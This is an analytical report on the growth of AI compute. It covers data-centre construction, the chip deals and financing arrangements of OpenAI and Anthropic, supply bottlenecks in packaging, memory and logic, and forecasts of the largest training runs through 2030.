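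A site under construction will probably open, but not necessarily on time. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that five sites with buildings standing would each pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene did so two to four months later than forecast. Fairwater Atlanta was due in March but has 636 MW of IT power, which corresponds to only 760–890 MW for the whole site. Prometheus was due in May but has reached only 810–950 MW.

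The delay can be much longer when only part of a campus has been built. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected one of Amazon's Mississippi sites to grow from 214,000 to 514,000 H100-equivalents that September. A month later, Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* put the expected date at early 2028. At Fairwater Wisconsin, Microsoft had already laid a foundation for the third building when it redesigned that part of the campus.

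The Abilene expansion had a permit application, cleared land and an expected tenant, but it lost the tenant within five months of the start of clearing. Hyperion's contract for a 1.8 GW grid connection supports Meta's promise of 2 GW, but not 5 GW. A contract also doesn't supply electricity by itself, and at Prometheus the gas plants came into service after the tents they were meant to power. The stages therefore don't always follow the order in the table, and a site's slowest part limits its progress.

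### Local limits and the 1–5 GW range

Electricity is the most common local limit. At least three of the seven US Stargate sites will generate their own power from gas, which avoids the queue for a grid connection but makes the site more expensive. Water is another concern, and at least six of the sites will use closed-loop cooling, which does not evaporate water. This cooling uses more electricity, especially in a hot climate. Epoch AI estimates that the Shackelford County site will need about 2 GW in total to support 1.4 GW of computing equipment.

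Residents and local governments can also stop a site from growing. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and the Michigan site faces local opposition. Neither has much affected Stargate's total so far, because Lordstown was always a small part of the plan and work in Michigan has continued. A ban would matter more at a site such as Hyperion, where Meta wants to more than double the size of the first phase.

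Three sites have already passed 1 GW, the lower end of the 1–5 GW range projected in 2024 for the largest campus of 2030. If current schedules hold, at least six sites will each have between 2.0 and 2.7 GW by the end of 2028: Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle, Colossus 2, Hyperion and Stargate's sites in New Mexico and Shackelford County. That is around the middle of the projected range on a logarithmic scale, two years before 2030.

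A report by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecasts that a leading training run could need more than 4 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. The largest site in Epoch AI's current projections would supply only about two-thirds of that. To reach 4 GW, a developer could connect two of the 2028 campuses or build a larger one. New Carlisle and Abilene each took more than two years to reach their first gigawatt, so work on a 4 GW site for 2030 would probably have to begin by 2027.

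## Chip deals, chip output and financing

In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced agreements with three chip companies for 26 GW in total, more than twenty times the power of its campus in Abilene. Anthropic has since promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. World chip output has grown fast enough to make orders of this size plausible. It is less clear how much of the announced capacity is firm and whether the two companies can keep paying for it.

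### What the agreements commit the companies to

| Agreement | Announced size | Kind of commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Nvidia | At least 10 GW | Letter of intent | From late 2026 |
| OpenAI and AMD | 6 GW | Purchases in stages | From late 2026 |
| OpenAI and Broadcom | 10 GW | Term sheet | Late 2026 to the end of 2029 |
| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 GW | Conditional on Anthropic's commercial performance | From 2027 |
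| Anthropic and Amazon | Several gigawatts | Minimum payment of $110.0 billion | First gigawatt in 2026, the rest over several years |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | – | Minimum payment of $44.9 billion | Payable as Microsoft delivers capacity |

The largest agreement is also one of the least binding. OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent with Nvidia for 10 GW of chips. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt went into use. In December 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still had no final agreement (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in early 2026, according to Enki AI's *AI Compute Financing, $35 B Apollo Deal for Anthropic, 3.5 GW Target*, but it is unclear whether a contract for the 10 GW followed. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, using Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips.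 Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of July, according to Epoch AI, so OpenAI is unlikely to have a full gigawatt of them by the end of the year.

AMD and OpenAI announced their agreement, which starts with 1 GW in the second half of 2026, in October 2025. OpenAI can earn up to 160 million AMD shares by meeting milestones. In the same month, OpenAI and Broadcom signed a term sheet, an outline of a contract, for chips that OpenAI designs and Broadcom supplies. Broadcom had begun shipping the first of these chips by September 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

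Anthropic's commitments are firmer. Its amended IPO filing lists minimum payments of $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, including $121.3 billion to Google. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the computing capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver that capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

The 3.5 GW deal of April 2026 is for Google's AI chips (TPUs), which Broadcom supplies and helps develop. Anthropic called the deal its biggest compute commitment so far, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. But Broadcom told regulators that Anthropic's access depends on its continued commercial performance (Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*). Anthropic has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from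 SpaceX through 2029, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

### Why the gigawatts do not add up

A gigawatt of chips needs a data centre with a gigawatt of power, and different companies often announce the two separately. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives an example. Lenders are paying for more than 1 GW of TPU systems for Anthropic, and other lenders are paying for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. A forecaster who adds the two announcements gets

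1.0 + 1.43 = 2.43 GW

These data centres will house the TPUs, so the real capacity is at most 1.43 GW, and adding the capacity of the data centres to that of the TPUs overstates it by 70%. The financing can be added, because Anthropic needs both the chips and the buildings. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for the chips and $15.2 billion for the buildings, a total of $49.7 billion.

The same double counting is possible on a much larger scale. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 GW of systems for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. That figure probably includes much of the capacity the two developers had already agreed to take from Broadcom. OpenAI's 10 GW of Nvidia chips would also need data centers, some of which are presumably Stargate campuses already counted in a separate 10 GW total.

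Companies also use "gigawatt" for different quantities. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the rule of thumb that 1 GW of rated chip power requires about 2 GW of power at the site.

OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, far below 26 GW. Outside forecasters expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW at the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

### Can chipmakers supply this much?

By late 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, rated at over 10 GW in total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Including servers and cooling, the total is roughly 20 GW. OpenAI had therefore announced deals for more power than all the AI chips in the world were using.

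Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. In 2023, when Nvidia introduced the H100 in large numbers, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3x a year since 2022 is compatible with these figures because it measures the total stock of chips and includes the 2023 surge. But extending 3.3x a year for five years gives four times as much growth as extending 2.5x. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

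The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, which means that chipmakers sold about 13 million that year. Growth of 2.5x would take sales in 2026 to

13 million × 2.5 ≈ 33 million H100-equivalents

At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the 2026 chip output would need about 28 GW of IT power. If the 26 GW in OpenAI's deals arrived evenly over four years, each year's share would use the equivalent of less than a quarter of that output. So chip production does not rule out the deals, even though other developers want the same chips.

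Broadcom's TPU shipments show how quickly a supplier can expand. In the third quarter of 2026 it shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by 65% in three months, and their total computing power doubled because Broadcom had also moved to a more powerful model. That quarter's shipments exceeded OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. In October 2025 Anthropic and Google confirmed demand for at least a million TPUs, which SemiAnalysis had reported a month earlier. At its third-quarter rate, Broadcom would ship a million in less than four months.

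The 2024 projection put the number of H100-equivalents available for training in 2030 at 20–400 million. The table shows how many AI chips the world would have bought by the end of 2030 if sales reached 33 million in 2026 and then grew at different rates. The last column compares each total with the 39 million H100-equivalents needed for a 100-day run of 2e29 FLOP.

| Growth in yearly sales after 2026 | H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2030 | Share needed for 2e29 FLOP |
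|---|---|---|
| None | 185 million | 21% |
| 1.5x a year | 460 million | 9% |
| 2.5x a year | 2.1 billion | 2% |

These totals include chips for inference, chips not yet installed and old chips that owners may have retired, so they are not directly comparable with the projection's range. Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips can be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Even so, chip supply now looks like a weaker limit on the projected run than it did in 2024. If sales stopped growing, the run would need about a fifth of the world's chips, but with any substantial growth it would need less than a tenth.

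### Packaging, memory and logic

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the data. Advanced packaging joins them closely enough to exchange data at high speed. All three are hard to make, and a shortage of any one limits output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic.

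Packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which packages most AI chips, could process roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Its capacity grew by about 160% in 2024, above the 30% to 100% a year that the 2024 projection assumed for chip production, and by about 90% in 2025, near the top of that range. Total computing power grows faster than the number of packaged chips because each new generation also does more work per chip.

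As packaging became easier to get, memory ran short. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three large suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are effectively sold out and that the shortage is expected to last through 2027. Newer chips need far more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, about twice as much as the H200. Memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in the four chip designers' component spending in 2025, and for about two-thirds of their component costs by the end of the year. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the suppliers.

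Advanced logic leaves more room for growth, because phones and computers still use most of it and AI companies can outbid the companies that make them. But that room may run out before 2030. If AI chips used 12% of the supply in 2025, and their use doubled each year while total supply stayed the same, they would use 96% in 2028. New factories would delay this. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, partly because Nvidia is moving Rubin to a newer manufacturing process.

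### Spending more than the business brings in

Most of the money for chips and data centres has come from a few large cloud and internet companies, often called hyperscalers. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. From the spring of 2023 to early 2026, their capital spending grew about 70% a year and their cash flow about 23%. If these trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

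Epoch AI found in June that Oracle was already spending more than it brought in and that Amazon was about to. On current trends, Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. These dates are simple extrapolations and could be too early if the new data centres bring in more revenue.

All five companies are profitable, but a profitable company can still run out of cash because it pays for equipment immediately and deducts the cost from profits over several years. Amazon's operating cash flow rose by 30% over the year to early 2026, but its cash left after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

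Once spending exceeds cash flow, companies need savings or outside investors to increase it further. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder. FactSet (2026) also lists large leases among the five companies' financing methods.

So far investors have not made AI companies cut back on spending. Between January and July 2026, analysts raised their forecasts of that year's AI capital spending from about $485 billion to $730 billion. In the 2024 projection, the chips for a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP cost around $200 billion, just over a quarter of the $730 billion forecast. The industry can therefore afford such a run, but a single developer would need an unusually large share of the industry's spending.

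### How Anthropic borrows through its suppliers

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has the profits of a hyperscaler. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI studied how Anthropic funded the plan and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

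Investors finance the TPUs by lending to a company set up only to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the loans, and if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, so the debt never greatly exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it.

Broadcom promises to cover much of the loss if Anthropic defaults, and this makes most of the debt cheaper:

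| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Covered by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The 2.75-percentage-point gap between A2 and B is an upper limit on what Broadcom's promise is worth to the lenders, because the gap also reflects that A2 is repaid first. The $4.5 billion matters more than its size suggests because it shows that some investors will lend against Anthropic's own promise to pay.

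The five data centres have a similar arrangement. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents them for Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders still charge 7.75% interest at Lake Mariner in New York, the one site whose terms Epoch AI examines closely. Epoch AI thinks the lenders are worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

Epoch AI's conclusion has held up since it published the study in August 2026. In October Anthropic announced another chip lease, worth $63 billion, with deliveries starting in 2027. This time, if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers only the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and the equipment's resale price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and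 the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability is about two-thirds of the deal, compared with more than four-fifths in the earlier one, so lenders have accepted more of the risk.

These deals are small compared with what the companies plan. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, the 20 GW that Broadcom and its partners hope to finance would cost about $700 billion. Lenders that can provide $35 billion or $63 billion at a time may not be able to provide ten times as much by 2028.

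### OpenAI's budget to 2030

In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The first figure covers about three more years and may include capacity that OpenAI hoped to add late in the period, so the cut may be smaller than many readers thought.

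The lower figure would mean much slower growth. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026. If the $600 billion covers 2026 to 2030, it leaves $550 billion for the last four years, which requires growth of about 45% a year:

$50 billion × (1.45 + 1.45² + 1.45³ + 1.45⁴) ≈ $550 billion

OpenAI's spending has recently been growing about 3x a year. Chips become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, so its compute would grow about 1.9x a year. If OpenAI had about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, four times as many as a year before, it would have

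7 million × 1.9⁴ ≈ 90 million

at the end of 2030. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need 39 million, or 43% of them. Even the smaller budget would thus allow the projected run, but only if OpenAI gave it a far larger share of its chips than it gave GPT-6 Astra. The budget also dates from February, and OpenAI may have raised it since.

### Circular funding and revenue growth

Anthropic's totals are just as hard to compare. The company blacked out the combined figure in its October filing, so journalists made their own estimates (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one of the lower estimates.

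| Total | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, September 2026 | Ten years of spending, about 80% of it unavoidable |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune, October 2026 | $417 billion of agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch, October 2026 | Firm commitments and possible spending together |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's updated filing | Data-centre commitments through 2045 |

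Critics worry that Anthropic has to pay for most of this even if its income falls. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these fixed payments with customers who can leave at any time.

Chip suppliers also provide or back much of the financing for their own sales. Broadcom supplies the chips that Anthropic leases, guarantees part of the debt that paid for them, and has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. In a $35 billion deal between Anthropic and the cloud company Lambda, Nvidia reportedly holds the lease on the data centre, supplies the chips and owns part of Lambda (Vested Finance, *Anthropic's $35 Billion Cloud Deal*). This kind of funding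 can raise a supplier's sales before customers have paid for any of the computing.

Circular funding, like supplier lending in other industries, is not harmful in itself, but it becomes dangerous if several companies lose money at the same time. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, argues that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system. Anthropic's terms could make a bad year worse by taking away cheap funding when the company most needs it. If it misses its revenue conditions, the interest on Broadcom's loans rises from 9% to 13%, and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Investors may also find the risk hard to see because, as Forkast points out, the chip-leasing companies hold the debt and it does not appear in Anthropic's own accounts.

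Anthropic's growing revenue from users weakens the claim that suppliers are merely paying for their own sales. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, so lenders who judged it by the earlier figure underestimated what it could repay. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

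Anthropic will still need much more revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice its annualized revenue for that quarter. To keep earning about $2 per dollar of compute, Anthropic would need revenue of around $210 billion a year, 4.6 times that quarter's pace. This is possible, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, but its margins shrank in the third quarter as compute costs rose. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the average cost of the five deals for about 17 months with no revenue.

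The revenue argument is strong for the capacity due in 2027, most of which already has buyers and lenders. It is weaker for 2029 and 2030, because companies have not yet ordered many of those chips and could cancel plans or borrow less if revenue disappoints. Chips already in use would remain usable after a default, and lenders would try to lease them to someone else. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks TPUs would be harder to lease than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers have software that runs on TPUs.

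## Forecasts that carry the trend on to 2030

Companies have not yet ordered many of the chips they would use in 2030, so forecasts for that year rely mostly on past trends. The forecasts published in 2025 were close to the 2024 projection. In them, the leading cluster of 2030 costs about $200 billion and needs 9 to 10 GW of power, and the largest training run uses about 1e29 FLOP. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's researchers worked on most of these forecasts and used much of the same data.

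### The leading cluster of 2030

In April 2025 Pilz and colleagues extended the growth of AI supercomputers to 2030. They took the 57 systems that had ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up, from 2019 to early 2025, and fitted a separate trend to each property. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5x a year, about equally from more chips (1.6x) and from faster chips (1.6x). Hardware cost grew 1.9x a year and power 2.0x. They then applied these rates to xAI's Colossus:

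| Date | H100-equivalents | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2030 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

Small differences in growth rates change the 2030 forecast considerably. If power doubled every year, the 2030 cluster would need about 11 GW, while the 9 GW figure fits a doubling every 13 months, which the paper also gives. Clusters owned by companies had grown 2.7x a year, faster than those of governments and universities, and that rate would make the 2030 cluster 1.5 times as fast as projected. The data also cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

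Pilz and colleagues did not work out how large a run such a cluster could do, but the standard formula gives an answer. The 2030 cluster would have a speed of 2e22 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about twice that in 8-bit. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, it would do

4e22 × 0.40 × 8.64e6 ≈ 1.4e29 FLOP

A run of 2e29 FLOP would take it less than five months.

They thought the cost and the number of chips were achievable. Housing the cluster would add about $90 billion to the $200 billion for hardware, but in 2025 Microsoft already planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure and Amazon's cloud division more than $100 billion. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of the world's production in 2030, depending on how fast production grew. They were more doubtful about power. A 2 GW cluster seemed likely to be feasible in 2028, but a 9 GW cluster at a single site would probably face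 severe problems with permits and equipment. They expected companies to spread runs over several sites, as Google had reportedly done for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

So far, the largest site, Colossus 2, is ahead of this forecast. At the end of November 2026 it had 1.475 million H100-equivalents and about 1.7 GW, compared with about 1 million and 1 GW on the trend.

### A thousand times which model?

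In September 2025, Epoch AI published *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It argued that training compute would probably keep growing 4x to 5x a year, and that the largest models of 2030 would take about 1e29 FLOP to train, 1,000 times as much as "today's largest models".

These two figures imply that the largest models of 2025 had taken about 1e26 FLOP. But Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4, released two months earlier, is 5e26, and 1e29 is only 200 times that. Epoch AI does not name the model it was comparing with. The multiplier probably comes from the growth rate, since five years at 4x a year gives

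4⁵ = 1,024

A baseline of 1e26 FLOP also roughly fits some other leading models of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 at an estimated 1.5e26. Elsewhere, *AI in 2030* compares the increase to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which was about 10,000-fold in Epoch AI's 2024 projection. The thousandfold multiplier is therefore too imprecise for calculations. Applying it to Grok 4 would give 5e29 FLOP, five times the actual forecast.

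The absolute figure is easier to test. The table shows how fast the compute used in the largest run would have to grow to reach 1e29 or 2e29 FLOP at the end of 2030, starting from Grok 4 or from the low and high estimates for GPT-6 Astra.

| Starting point | Size | Growth needed for 1e29 | Growth needed for 2e29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5e26 FLOP | 2.6x a year | 3.0x a year |
| Astra, September 2026, low estimate | 3e26 FLOP | 3.8x a year | 4.5x a year |
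| Astra, September 2026, high estimate | 1e27 FLOP | 2.9x a year | 3.4x a year |

Starting from Grok 4, the largest run could reach the forecast of 1e29 FLOP with much slower growth than the 4x to 5x a year that Epoch AI expected. At 4x a year, it would reach 1e30 FLOP by the end of 2030, ten times the forecast. If the low estimate for Astra is right, however, growth could be only slightly slower than Epoch AI expected for the largest run to still reach 1e29.

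The drop from 2e29 FLOP in the 2024 projection to 1e29 is too small to count as a real cut. At 4x growth a year, training compute doubles in six months, and Epoch AI rounded both numbers.

### What the forecast assumes about money and power

Epoch AI considered investment the largest uncertainty. *AI in 2030* puts the cost of a leading cluster at about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP in 2025. Epoch AI's summary of the same work, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, says only that the cost would exceed $100 billion. The case for such spending depends on revenue. If the leading AI companies' revenue kept growing about 3x a year, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Investors might also pay in advance if they expected AI to take over much of the work people do at computers. Epoch AI calculated that doubling output on half of all remote work tasks could raise GDP by 7%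 to 10%, but it doubted that companies could adopt AI quickly enough for this to happen by 2030.

The financial assumptions have held up so far. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with its earlier projection. Anthropic's revenue, at least, has grown far faster than 3x a year. But in 2025 Epoch AI could point to spending plans only as far as 2028, and it relied on the trend for 2029 and 2030.

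Epoch AI also extrapolated the power used by the largest training runs. That power had grown 2.1x a year, which would bring it to about 10 GW by 2030. The 2024 projection was only about 6 GW for a run with twice as much compute, so the newer forecast implies more than three times as much power per FLOP.

The likely explanation is the length of runs. Without the longer runs assumed in 2024, 1e29 FLOP would take about 8.5 GW, close to the newer figure of 10 GW. *AI in 2030* expects run lengths to level off, citing reports that leading runs had settled at around two months. Epoch AI did not calculate the 10 GW this way, so the match may be partly coincidence.

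Epoch AI's joint report with EPRI, which puts a leading run at more than 4 GW, is compatible with a smaller build-out. Epoch AI researchers You and Owen estimated in 2025 that the power used by all AI would grow 1.5x to 2x a year, so if the largest run's power grew 2.1x a year, that run would take a rising share of the total. *AI in 2030* says that runs above a few gigawatts may be impossible to organise by 2030, but expects developers to get around the problem with on-site gas, solar panels with batteries, and training across several sites. Gas has since worked at Colossus 2 and Abilene, but at a gigawatt or two per site.

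The forecast also assumes that developers find enough data. Epoch AI estimated that people have written between 100 trillion and 1 quadrillion tokens of public text, and that training could plausibly use it up before 2027. It expected text written by models to make up the shortfall. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, which is slightly more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. It is uncertain how much of such text is useful for training.

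### Counting the models of 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various levels of training compute by the end of 2028, because laws such as the EU's AI Act base obligations on training compute. This required forecasting how much compute the AI industry will use and how developers will divide it among models.

They had two estimates of growth. The total training compute of known models grew 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023. A forecast by Dean put the growth in compute used for AI at 3.4x a year, made up of 2.25x growth in the world's stock of AI computing power and a 1.5x rise in the share of it in use. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight:

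(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1

They describe this weighting as subjective.

Next they assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and inference. Estimates of this split vary widely. Dean expected training to get only 20% by the end of 2027, while its share in an economic model by Epoch AI was 90% in 2024 and 70% in 2028.

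Finally, they assumed that the largest run would take between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022. They considered low shares more likely because they expected more companies to train very large models.

A rough reconstruction shows how much the last assumption matters. The models released in 2023 took 1.35e26 FLOP in total. Five years of growth at 4.1x, with the cut in training's share from 40% to 30%, gives

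1.35e26 × 4.1⁵ × (30 ÷ 40) ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP

for all the models of 2028 together. The largest run would then be about 6e27 FLOP with a 5% share and 6e28 with 50%. The 2024 projection's growth path, at 4.1x a year from Llama 3.1 405B, reaches about 2e28 at the end of 2028, in the middle of this range. If training got 20% of all compute instead of 30%, each figure would fall by a third, which is a small change compared with the tenfold range in the largest run's share.

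The table gives their median counts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Training compute above | Models by the end of 2026 | Models by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 1e27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| 1e28 FLOP | 0 | 3 (0–8) |
| 1e29 FLOP | 0 | 0 |

Epoch AI expected faster growth, with more than 200 models above 1e26 FLOP at the start of 2030.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its ranges. This is a weak test because they fitted the method to data from those same years. They forecast 3 to 11 models above 1e26 FLOP by the end of 2025, and the known count of three or four is at the bottom of that range.

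### Why runs grew faster than clusters

If the fastest clusters grew 2.5x a year, it may seem odd that the largest runs grew 4x to 5x. A run can outgrow its cluster if it lasts longer, uses less precise arithmetic or takes up more of the machine. Figures from Pilz and colleagues account for nearly all the difference:

| What the figure includes | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Speed of the ten leading clusters, 16-bit arithmetic | 2.5x |
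| Company-owned clusters only | 2.7x |
| Company-owned clusters, in the fastest number format their chips support | 3.0x |
| The same clusters, with runs lasting 1.4x longer each year | 4.2x |

The last figure equals the growth that Epoch AI found in the largest runs from 2018 to 2024. Pilz and colleagues also compared the clusters' speed with the speed that the largest runs would have needed. The needed speed grew 3.4x a year, compared with 3.0x for the clusters, but the difference was not statistically significant.

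Run length is the hardest part of this growth to continue. If it kept growing 1.4x a year, the largest runs of 2030 would last about 16 months, much longer than developers would probably find worthwhile. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed only once, which adds about 15% a year when spread over five years.

The remaining option is for each run to use more of its cluster. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest runs required. This overstates the spare capacity, because the comparison counted a chip's 8-bit speed even where developers trained in 16-bit. If all of the capacity were usable, raising a run's share from a tenth of the cluster to all of it over five years would multiply the run's annual growth by about 1.6. With clusters growing 2.5x a year, that would be enough for runs to grow 4x a year.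 But not every developer has this much spare capacity. Grok 4 took the equivalent of about 51 days of Colossus's full capacity.

The next table starts from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP and shows how large a training run would be after five years of growth if runs kept using the same share of their clusters.

| What continues until mid-2030 | Growth a year | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of leading clusters in 16-bit arithmetic | 2.5x | 5e28 FLOP |
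| Growth of company clusters, including faster number formats | 3.0x | 1.2e29 FLOP |
| The same, with ever longer runs | 4.2x | 6.5e29 FLOP |

Epoch AI's forecast of 1e29 FLOP does not depend on longer runs, but its growth rate of 4x to 5x a year probably does. Since 2024, the largest single site has grown about 3.3x a year, somewhat faster than these cluster trends. A run spread over several sites could grow faster still, up to the limit of the developer's total compute.

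### One run's share of the world's chips

*AI in 2030* expected the world's installed AI computing power to grow 2.3x a year, about half as fast as training runs. Epoch AI considered these growth rates compatible because a leading run used only about 2.5% of that power while it was running, and later runs could use a larger share.

That room runs out quickly, however. After five years of growth at 4x, against 2.3x for the world's chips, the run's share would be

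2.5% × (4 ÷ 2.3)⁵ ≈ 40%

Installed computing power has grown faster than Epoch AI expected. It roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Publications* gives annual growth of 2.6x for November 2026. The table shows the share of installed computing power that one training run would need after five years, if it lasts no longer than today's runs.

| Growth in the world's AI computing power | Share needed if runs grow 4x a year | Share needed if runs grow 5x a year |
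|---|---|---|
| 2.3x a year | 40% | 121% |
| 2.6x a year | 22% | 66% |
| 3.0x a year | 11% | 32% |

Growth of 5x a year would require more computing power than the world would have, based on Epoch AI's own figure for chips. Growth of 4x a year is possible in all three cases, but one developer would have to control at least a tenth of the world's AI chips and use them all for one run. OpenAI had about that share at the end of 2025, but it needed those chips for all its work.

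To return to 4x growth, the largest training run will have to use a growing share of the world's AI chips. That share has recently fallen. GPT-6 Astra's chips made up at most 1.6% of the AI computing power operating at the end of 2025.

### Whether inference will crowd out training

*AI in 2030* argues that demand for inference will not hold back training, because developers can trade one for the other. By its estimate, a model trained with ten times as much compute needs about a tenth of the inference compute to produce work of the same quality. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could then raise training to 10 units and need only 10 for inference, reducing its total from 101 to 20. Under this tradeoff, total compute is lowest when it is split equally between training and inference, so a developer that expects more customers should also use more compute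 for training.

In practice, inference had been getting 60% to 80% of compute in the cases that Epoch AI had found. The rate at which training compute can be traded for inference compute may also change. Epoch AI notes that if large training runs had to compete for scarce power at a few sites, while inference could run anywhere, a larger share of compute would go to inference.

Customer demand has since grown very quickly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens with a model of fixed size grows about 3.4x a year. The number of tokens that AI services process has been growing about 10x a year. If both rates continued for two years, the ratio of demand to supply would rise almost ninefold. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because it does not know how large the models behind those tokens are. It expects a shortage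 to raise the price of the best models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones.

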